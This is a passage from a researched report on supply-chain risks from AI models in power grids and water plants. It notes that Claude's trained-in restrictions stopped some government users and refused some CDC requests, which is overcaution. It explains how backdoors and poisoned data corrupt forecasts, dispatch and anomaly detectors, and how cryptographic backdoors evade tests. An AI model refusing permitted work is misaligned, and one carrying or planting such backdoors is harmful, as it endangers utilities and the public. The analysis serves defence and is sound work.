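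The BadNets trigger worked about 90% of the time, whereas mentioning Tibet changed the outcome in about 8% of responses. A saboteur might choose a weak effect because it is hard to notice. A customer would need about 400 responses to prompts that mention Tibet and 400 to prompts that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A utility whose contractor used R1 to write control software would have the same security holes whatever the cause, but the cause matters more for deciding whether to trust DeepSeek's next model.

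### The dispute over Anthropic's designation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

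In a four-page memo setting out the government's technical argument, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". According to the California court, the government later backed away from much of this. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model, and offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy deployed on Pentagon systems. Such a copy doesn't change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use.

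On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the California designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case, because the day after the designation Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

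The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation on 25 September, voting two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

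The facts behind the two rulings are compatible. Anthropic can determine through training what a copy of Claude will refuse to do, even if it can't reach that copy after deployment. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice. A hospital or water utility could have a similar problem in an emergency even if no one had tampered with its model.

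The two laws are also worded differently. The law in the California case concerns what "an adversary" may do to sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person" and includes someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the law in the Washington case, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

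Katsas had raised a more technical objection at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the Pentagon would soon need a newer model, so it mattered little whether the judges focused on the current one. This is a gap in Anthropic's evidence, since every replacement gives the developer another chance to change the model's behaviour. Testing before deployment helps less than Lin's ruling implies, because the BadNets and Lazarus models also did well on ordinary tests. But both points apply equally to every AI supplier.

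On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Its lawyer had told the judges the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

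Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, criticises the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. The designation under the Washington law stands until the court rehears the case. The California ruling against the other designation was still in effect when the appeals court ruled.

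Neither court found that Anthropic had secretly manipulated Claude. The appeals court was deciding whether the Pentagon had enough support for finding a risk, and the restrictions it cited were ones Anthropic openly acknowledged. Any company that trains a model could plant something in it, and an operator can check its own contracts and network connections to learn what further access the vendor has. Showing that a vendor has used that ability requires an altered file, an internal record or a repeatable change in behaviour, together with some evidence of intent.

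### Local hosting, open weights and several suppliers

An operator that runs a model on its own machines can prevent the vendor from reading its requests, changing the model unnoticed or switching it off. But anything planted in the model before delivery remains, and each new version brings the same risk. The operator also becomes responsible for securing the machines. If it rents them, the cloud company gains much of the access the vendor lost. The Pentagon, for example, used Claude through other companies' platforms.

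When local hosting is impractical, CISA recommends sending data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to that network. A compromised hosted model could then give a utility a bad demand forecast but couldn't open a circuit breaker.

Operators can host an open-weight model locally without the developer's permission, and outsiders can investigate it. CrowdStrike ran R1 without DeepSeek's servers, so it could show that the model's refusals came from the weights. But nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by reading its weights, and the developer may not have published the training data. Several prominent open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, so an operator that chooses open weights to avoid depending on a US vendor may get a model trained under Chinese content rules.

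The origin of an open model can also be hard to see. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found much the same biases, often more extreme. An operator whose inventory listed only "Llama" would not know that DeepSeek had influenced the model.

Comparing models from several suppliers can reveal a fault that testing one model would miss. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning: Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations* (2025) recommends running different models on the same problem and investigating when one disagrees with the rest. If three models forecast tomorrow's peak demand at 900, 910 and 640 megawatts, the operator knows which to check first. With two models, it would know that something was wrong but not which model to suspect. The comparison fails if the suppliers all built on the same poisoned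 dataset or base model. Each extra supplier with access to the network also gives intruders another way in.

A second supplier is also useful if the first becomes unavailable. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Replacing a model that other systems depend on takes longer. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

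## How would a compromised component disrupt a power grid, water plant or other service?

A compromised model harms the public only if a person or machine acts on its output and no later safeguard limits the damage. In a power grid, the safeguards include operators' judgement, spare generators, and devices that disconnect overloaded lines. Some of these work independently of the AI, but others rely on the same data and can fail at the same time.

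### Bad advice in a control room

Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a transmission operator's assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because an adversary has compromised one of its sources. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 400 megawatts (MW) and can safely carry 600. The assistant wrongly reports a fault on one line and recommends switching it off. If the operator does that, the other line must carry all 800 MW.

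The first safeguard is the operator, who may know that the line is healthy. But people often trust automated advice too much and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

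Trained operators may do better than that. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies that did this still found a bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

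The operator in the scenario is also short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that findings are mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. None of this evidence shows how often grid operators accept bad advice, though a control-room exercise could measure it.

Software can check the advice before anyone acts on it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes which extra lines to open when a utility has had to take others out of service. The model writes its plans in a fixed format that makes them easy to verify. In the example above, the software would reject the plan because a standard power-flow calculation would show 800 MW on a 600 MW line.

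*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) simulated a check of this kind on a small standard test grid. A program standing in for a manipulated assistant proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials, and the check blocked all of them. This mainly shows that the software followed its own rules, because the check and the evaluation used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe. When the real line ratings were 20% lower than those in the model, the check accepted 30% of unsafe actions.

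Upstream manipulation can mislead both an assistant and its checker if they use the same equipment records. If those records wrongly rate the remaining line at 850 MW, the check will approve the switching action. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that a physics check in a simulated local grid approved 95% of unsafe requests when it used the same falsified readings as the AI agent. A check that used independent meters approved 3.1%, but it also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them close to the voltage limit.

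If the operator opens the line anyway, a protection relay should respond. A relay measures current or voltage and triggers a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. It doesn't use the assistant's output, so bad advice can't disable it. But it protects equipment and doesn't keep customers supplied. When it disconnects the overloaded line, the 800 MW shifts to other lines and may overload those too. Grid operators usually plan for the loss of any single major line or generator, but here the grid has lost two lines, the one the operator opened on the assistant's advice and the one the relay disconnected.

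Thapa and colleagues point out that the operator's action could also change protection settings. If an engineer raises a relay's limit on the assistant's advice, the relay is no longer an independent safeguard, so someone should calculate such settings without the assistant. Other software may also reuse the false information, which would delay containment even after the operator realises the first recommendation was wrong.

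### A false demand forecast

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and some power stations take many hours to start. Grid operators therefore decide a day ahead which generators to run, then adjust their output on the day, a step called dispatch. A bad forecast can leave too few generators running even when the grid has plenty.

Suppose demand will reach 9,000 MW at six tomorrow evening, but an altered model forecasts 8,000 MW. The operator schedules enough generation for the forecast plus a 3% reserve, or 8,240 MW in total. That leaves the grid 760 MW short. Several safeguards could still prevent a blackout:

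1. **A second forecast.** Another supplier's model, or a forecaster who remembers similar days, may expose the missing 1,000 MW before the schedule is final.
2. **Corrections on the day.** If demand runs above the forecast from the morning onwards, the operator can start fast generators or import power.
3. **Reserves.** Generators that are running below full output can supply the extra 240 MW.
4. **Load shedding.** The operator can disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied.
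5. **Automatic relays.** If the operator is too slow, the grid's frequency falls, and relays disconnect customers without waiting for instructions.

The first three keep everyone supplied. The last two cause a limited outage to prevent a much larger one.

Forecasting models often use weather data from outside companies. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of attacks on power-grid models, warns that an error of even one degree can badly distort a load forecast. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) measured this effect and showed how it can lead to load shedding. They falsified the temperatures given to an unaltered model, so this was an evasion attack. A backdoored model that produced the same false forecast would have the same consequences.

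The study's model forecast Swiss electricity demand, which normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, with an average error of 1.58%. An attacker who could query the model but didn't know its parameters shifted the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours by changing the temperature inputs by at most 1°F. Changes of up to 5°F shifted it by more than 1,200 MW. At a demand of 9,000 MW, the 3% reserve in the simulation would be 270 MW, which covers the model's usual error of about 140 MW but not an error of 500 MW.

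The researchers then used the forecasts to schedule generators in a small test grid on 122 days. The grid shed no load when the weather data was accurate. When the attacker knew the grid's layout and could change temperatures in the data by up to 5°F, the grid shed load on more than 100 of the days. Altering the forecast for a single location caused load shedding on more than 40 days.

The simulated grid had enough power stations, with generating capacity of more than 1.5 times its peak load, but the wrong ones were running. The simulation included reserves, line capacities and limits on how quickly generators can change their output. However, once the day-ahead schedule was set, nobody could start another generator, and nobody questioned the forecast. The experiment therefore leaves out the first two safeguards in the list and probably overstates how often a real grid would have to disconnect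 customers.

### Forecasts with a backdoor

A backdoor lets the attacker keep a forecast accurate until a chosen moment. *BACKTIME* (2024) introduced backdoors for models that forecast several related quantities at once, and its attack controlled the forecast for the next 12 time steps. *BadTime* (2025) extended this to 720 steps, which is 30 days of hourly data instead of half a day. A day-ahead schedule needs forecasts for more than 12 hours, so the longer range makes the attack more relevant to power grids.

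The attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which lists power consumption among the possible targets, assumes that the attacker controls the training dataset but doesn't know which model the developer will train on it. But the attacker must also insert the trigger into the recent measurements that the finished model reads, such as a utility's meter data.

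A forecasting error at three in the morning may do no harm, while a smaller one just before the evening peak may do a lot. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a backdoor, GridTroj, designed to worsen later decisions about running the grid rather than to maximize forecasting error. The paper tests it on four standard models of local distribution networks, using public data recorded every 15 minutes. The attacker could poison the training data and observe the inputs and outputs of the forecasting and scheduling software, but did not know how the forecasting model worked.

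The triggered forecasts led to worse decisions in all three tasks the researchers tried. The largest effect was in voltage control, where the goal is to minimise a combined score for wasted power and voltages outside their limits. That score averaged 87.3% above the best possible, compared with 11.0% for a clean model. But voltage violations remained rare, rising from 0.12% to 0.80%. In a task that scheduled batteries and power purchases, the average cost was 18.5% above the best possible, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. In a more complex task that also managed voltage and electric-vehicle charging, the figures were 27.8% and 3.1%.

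In one case study, the ability to cut back vehicle charging kept the problem small. The false forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back vehicle charging. When the researchers assumed that it could not cut back charging, the scheduling software found no plan that kept everything within limits. They describe this as a severe security failure, but the simulation didn't show what relays or operators would have done next.

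### Models that choose the dispatch

Some researchers want to replace the dispatch calculation with a neural network, which can answer much faster. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned three such networks using 200 examples from a simulated grid. Their attacker knew the training data, had a rough idea of the network's architecture, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%.

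Two of the three poisoned networks recommended dispatches that broke the grid's limits, for example by failing to balance supply and demand. The third never did, because its design forces every answer to stay within the limits, but it became less efficient. Its average distance from the best solution rose from 3.8% to 11.0%, while that of the other two rose above 200%.

Agah and colleagues argue that changes of 75% would be hard to notice because most of the values in their dataset were small, but a utility could catch changes this large by comparing the training data with its original records. The experiment's more useful finding is that poisoned data can't teach a model to break a limit that its structure enforces, although the limit itself has to be correct, as Rafy's results with false line ratings show.

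None of these experiments tested a backdoor in a model that predicts grid stability, meaning whether generators will stay synchronised after a disturbance. A wrong prediction could lead an operator to run the grid too close to its limits, but we can't estimate from the forecasting results how likely or serious that would be.

### A water plant that misses an attack

Water plants can use anomaly detectors, which learn the normal pattern of sensor readings and raise an alarm when readings differ from it. Much of the research uses data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore with six stages. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes one kind of attack in which a false reading shows that a tank is low, so water keeps flowing in until the tank overflows.

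Poisoning the detector can only hide this attack, so the attacker also has to falsify the reading to cause the overflow. Even if both steps succeeded, a separate switch that stops the pump at a dangerous water level would prevent the overflow, provided it doesn't rely on the falsified sensor. A worker might also see that the tank is full, but automation bias makes people overlook problems that an automated system has failed to flag, so staff who are used to a reliable alarm may check less carefully.

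Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT data in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. Their attacker could change the stored training data but not the data used to set the alarm threshold or test the detectors. The most damaging method was to add recordings of attacks to the training data as if they were normal operation. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are genuine, and has a maximum of 1.

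Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data cut the best detector's score from 0.88 to 0.44. The scores of some simpler detectors barely changed. One that used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, lost at most 0.045 in any test condition. But even with clean training data, it missed 31% of attack readings, compared with 20% for the best detector. A plant that chose it would routinely miss more attacks in return for protection against poisoning.

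The sharp fall in the best score may partly reflect how Ozbek and colleagues divided the data. Neighbouring, almost identical readings from the same attack could end up in both the poisoned training set and the test set, so a detector that had learned to accept one would also accept the other. An attack that looked different from the poisoned examples might be easier to detect. The researchers measured only detector scores and did not simulate any effect on the water.

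An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), reported much more reassuring results for neural detectors that keep learning while the plant runs. The attacker had to use false readings to change what the detector treated as normal, without setting off an alarm or causing false alarms later. This was possible for only four of the ten SWaT attacks tested, and the study concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

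The two results are compatible because the attackers had different access. In the earlier study, every false reading had to get past a working detector. Ozbek and colleagues' attacker edited stored records before training, when no detector was checking them. Upstream manipulation usually resembles the second case, so the earlier result gives little reassurance to a plant that buys a detector trained by someone else.

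### One model at ten operators

Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance per year of using a compromised model, and every compromise leads to a failure. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all ten operators fail in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. If all ten use the same model, one compromise affects them all, so the chance is 1%.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
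|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised operators per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one operator fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | $10^{-20}$ | 1% |

The expected number of affected operators stays the same because the shared model causes fewer incidents but each one affects ten operators. Someone assessing risk by the average alone would miss this difference, and so would an individual operator, whose own risk is 1% in both cases.

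The difference matters because operators rely on each other in emergencies. Suppose the grid in the forecasting example has nine neighbours of the same size. If only that grid has a false forecast, it is 760 MW short after using its own reserve, and its neighbours have 2,430 MW of reserves between them. They can cover the shortage if the connecting lines have room. If all ten grids use the same altered forecast, they are 7,600 MW short in total, and none has any reserve left to share.

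This risk can dominate even when operators share only some components. If a tenth of each operator's 1% risk comes from a shared component, the chance that all ten fail together is about 0.1%, which is $10^{17}$ times the chance if their models failed independently. The shared component could be a dataset or software library used by competing vendors.

Buying from different vendors helps, but it doesn't make failures fully independent. Xia cites experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same software. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

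Thapa and colleagues warn that AI can link systems that have no physical connection. Two island grids with no cable between them could fail on the same evening if they share a compromised model, and so could two hospitals in different countries that use the same program to identify patients at risk.

The 1% figure is an upper limit in practice, because a compromised model may never misbehave. A backdoor triggered by a certain date could affect all ten operators at once, while one triggered by a particular company's name might affect only that company. Sharing a model also has one advantage, because an operator that discovers the problem can warn the other nine, and a single corrected version can repair all ten systems.

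### The record of real harm

Thapa and colleagues describe how a poisoned forecast could lead to a dispatch error, then to relays disconnecting lines in a cascade, and finally to an outage across several systems. They assembled this sequence from the research literature and do not present it as something that has happened. In the main text of their survey, they name no confirmed infrastructure outage caused by upstream manipulation of AI.

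They also found little research on how such failures spread. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, 23 covered spread between systems, compared with 65 on how attackers get in and 157 on the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders. They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and say this is because such cascades are hard to observe and validate. These counts measure how much has been written on each subject, not how often attacks occur.

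The survey covered sources up to January 2026, so it missed the LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks later that year, but the known damage from those attacks was mainly stolen credentials.

The lack of a confirmed case in one survey is weak evidence that none has occurred. A manipulated forecast can look like an ordinary bad forecast, and an operator who follows bad advice may appear to have made a simple mistake. To tell the difference, investigators would need the exact model running at the time and its inputs and outputs.

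## Why do ordinary accuracy and robustness tests miss planted behaviour?

Before a model goes into service, operators usually check it by running it on examples with known answers and counting its mistakes. This measures how the model handles the inputs they expect, but an attacker can plant a behaviour with a trigger that those examples are very unlikely to contain.

### Rare triggers and random tests

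Average accuracy is cheap to measure. About 10,000 randomly chosen examples will usually give a model's error rate to within one percentage point, however many different inputs are possible. Finding a rare input can take far more tests. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs that a tester might draw contain the trigger, the chance that $n$ independent tests include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

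because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every test misses. Suppose one input in $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, is a trigger. A million random tests then have about a 0.023% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need nearly 13 billion tests, which would take about five months at a thousand tests a second.

Triggers this rare are easy to design. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The backdoored model divides the numbers in its input into groups and counts how many in each group are zero or above. It misbehaves only if the sequence of odd and even counts matches a pattern the attacker secretly chose. With 32 groups, an input has a one in $2^{32}$ chance of matching the pattern by luck. The attacker knows the pattern and can turn any input into a trigger by changing the sign of at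 most 32 numbers.

Even a test set that includes a triggered input may not reveal the backdoor. A model that is 97% accurate will make about 300 mistakes on 10,000 examples. The triggered input would add one more, and the tester would have no particular reason to investigate it.

### The rule of three

A tester who sees no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 10,000 tests without a dangerous recommendation put the rate below about 0.03%.

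This bound applies only if inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests, meaning that each kind of input is as common in use as it was in the tests. Suppose a water utility tests a model on 10,000 records from the past two years, and the trigger is a date next summer. None of the records contains that date, so the model passes every test. The 0.03% bound holds for inputs like those records, but on the trigger date, every input contains the trigger, and the model could fail on all of them. Testing another million old records would lower the bound but would not reduce the risk on that date, because those records don't contain the trigger either.

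Other attackers can supply the trigger themselves. Someone who can put a chosen phrase in a maintenance ticket can produce a one-in-four-billion input whenever they like.

Testers can use a wider range of examples, but they have to guess what to include. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, warns that a trigger in a language model can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Nobody can list all the texts that might express a concept.

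### Robustness to small changes

Adversarial robustness, in the broad sense, is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Standard tests measure something narrower, which is whether a small change to an input can cause a mistake. They try to estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\Delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

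where $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with correct answer $y$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The tester allows any change $\Delta$ up to size $\varepsilon$ and uses the worst loss that such a change can produce. For a demand forecast, $\varepsilon$ might be 1°F in each temperature reading.

A trigger can easily be larger than the changes a robustness test covers. An image test might let every pixel change by up to 3% of its range, while the yellow square in the BadNets experiment changed a few pixels by much more. Raising the limit, $\varepsilon$, helps only up to a point, because a large enough change turns a stop sign into a picture of something else, and the correct answer changes too. Text triggers such as a date or a company's name are also hard to describe as small changes to a text.

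A robustness test that looks for small input changes causing large output changes would miss a backdoor that does the reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker change an input a lot while the model's output barely moves. In a monitoring system, such a backdoor could make the model give almost the same output for altered readings as for the originals.

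Robustness tests can also miss a small trigger. Calculating the worst allowed change exactly is usually too slow, so testers search for it, often by following the changes that increase the loss most. In the example with 32 groups, an input that matches the pattern in 31 of them gets the same answer as one that matches in none, so partial matches do not guide the search towards the trigger. A failed search therefore does not rule out a harmful change.

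### The 2022 undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test exists for some backdoors if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

Their definition compares an honestly trained model, $f$, with a backdoored one, $\tilde f$. The attacker has a secret key for $\tilde f$ that can turn an input into a slightly different one with the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

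$$\big|\Pr[A(f)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde f)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(s).$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 when it flags a model as backdoored. The number $s$ is similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and $\mathrm{negl}(s)$ shrinks faster than $1/s$, $1/s^2$ or any other inverse power of $s$ as $s$ grows. The test therefore flags honest models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones, so it can't usefully tell them apart. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

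| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can use | The model's answers to any inputs the tester chooses | The whole model, including its weights, and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, or about hidden clusters in graphs, are hard to solve |
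| Can someone who sees a triggered input make others? | No | Yes |

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign files. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. To find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible without the attacker's private key. Someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

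The main white-box construction hides the backdoor in random numbers. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a classifier of the form

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ but leaves each list of numbers $g_i$ and each offset $b_i$ at its random starting value. The expression $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The attacker chooses a secret list $z$ and draws every $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,z\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $z$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

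$$\cos\big(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi t).$$

The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To anyone without $z$, the lists $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient test that distinguished them from such numbers would also solve problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random number generator.

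Undetectable backdoors also limit what robustness certificates can achieve. Suppose an honest training method produces models that small input changes can't fool, and an attacker can plant such backdoors in models that seem to come from it. An efficient certifying program that never approved a backdoored model would have to reject nearly all the honest ones too, because it couldn't tell them apart.

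### How far the theorem reaches

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. Modern networks have many layers, and training changes their weights in ways nobody can describe exactly.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used common Python libraries to build a backdoor activated by a secret key. On a task with 64 input numbers, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The key reversed 86.9% of predictions, rising to more than 99% after the researchers tightened one setting. None of their six statistical tests found a significant difference between the two models. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the researchers checked the tests only by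 comparing two clean models, which can't show whether the tests would detect a backdoor. They also say that models this small may not be cryptographically secure.

In the same experiment, a random key reversed about half of the predictions, so the model was easy to fool without the secret key. This fits a criticism by Bogdanov and colleagues that an outsider can efficiently find stronger attacks on this construction than the secret key provides.

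Their own backdoor works in deep networks if the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input, and the later layers roughly preserve distances. If the first layer turns $d$ numbers into $m$, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ in telling a backdoored model from an honest one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Such a tester could find the attacker's key by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't prove sabotage because honest models contain similar keys that nobody can find in practice.

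Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, tried a related method on two widely used types of image classifier. Triggered images received the attacker's chosen label 85% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by up to nine percentage points. The triggers sometimes worked almost as well on unaltered models. For one pair of classes, they succeeded 91% of the time before the alteration and 95% after it. The researchers conjecture that no practical test can detect the change, but they can't prove it because the distribution of trained weights is unknown and their secret direction is not random.

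*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. Its method relies on a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still far too inefficient for practical use, and even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated programs.

### Backdoors planted through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples can't have the secrecy of a digital signature. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training also fails.

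Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. The attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but neither side's models did better than chance on new inputs.

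The defender in this proof already has examples of triggers, so the result is more useful after an attack than before one. A utility that had recorded enough malicious inputs could train a model to recognise others. The result doesn't help a tester who has no examples and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists, and it doesn't apply when an attacker edits the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

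An operator may be able to neutralise a backdoor that no test can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The method it describes does not rely on the model's direct answer to a given input.

Suppose demand rises in a straight line with temperature, and an operator wants a forecast for 30°C. The operator queries the model at two other temperatures, chosen at random. If it forecasts 8,500 MW at 20°C and 8,750 MW at 25°C, the line through those points gives 9,000 MW at 30°C. A backdoor that makes the model forecast 8,000 MW at 30°C has no effect, because the operator never uses that forecast. The attacker can't corrupt most of the other forecasts too, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. Repeating the calculation with other random pairs and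 taking the median protects against an occasional bad forecast.

With more than one input variable, the method picks pairs of points on a line through the input of interest so that each point looks like a typical input. It needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables. But the method requires the true relationship to be close to a straight line, and electricity demand often rises in both hot and cold weather. The paper also covers polynomials and some simple decision rules, and shows that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data.

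Small errors can also grow a lot. With 100 input variables, the basic version guarantees a forecast within 100 MW only if the model is accurate to within 0.05 MW on most ordinary inputs. A better version reduces this growth when the noise in the true data is harmless, but the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in real systems.

Randomised smoothing is a simpler method in which the operator adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralise triggers much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the answers less accurate. Smoothing also fails if the attacker has made the model wrong throughout the area around a chosen input, because all the noisy copies then get wrong answers.

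A customer could instead require cryptographic proof that the vendor trained the model as agreed, using random numbers from the customer. This would block the white-box constructions in the 2022 paper, which tamper only with the randomness. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof gives much less protection when the customer relies on the vendor's expertise to decide how to train the model.

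### Worst-case results and real attackers

A backdoor that activates on a future date can pass an accuracy test without advanced cryptography. The theorem shows that some backdoors can evade every efficient test, but many real and experimental attacks leave detectable signs. The BadNets attack reduced accuracy on one class of sign, Lazarus edits leave traces in the weights, and the malicious GGUF models contained readable instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors from data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can detect signs of them.

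The theorem also assumes that the tester has no trusted copy of the model. An operator with the hash of an honest version could detect a substitution immediately, however well the attacker had hidden the backdoor.

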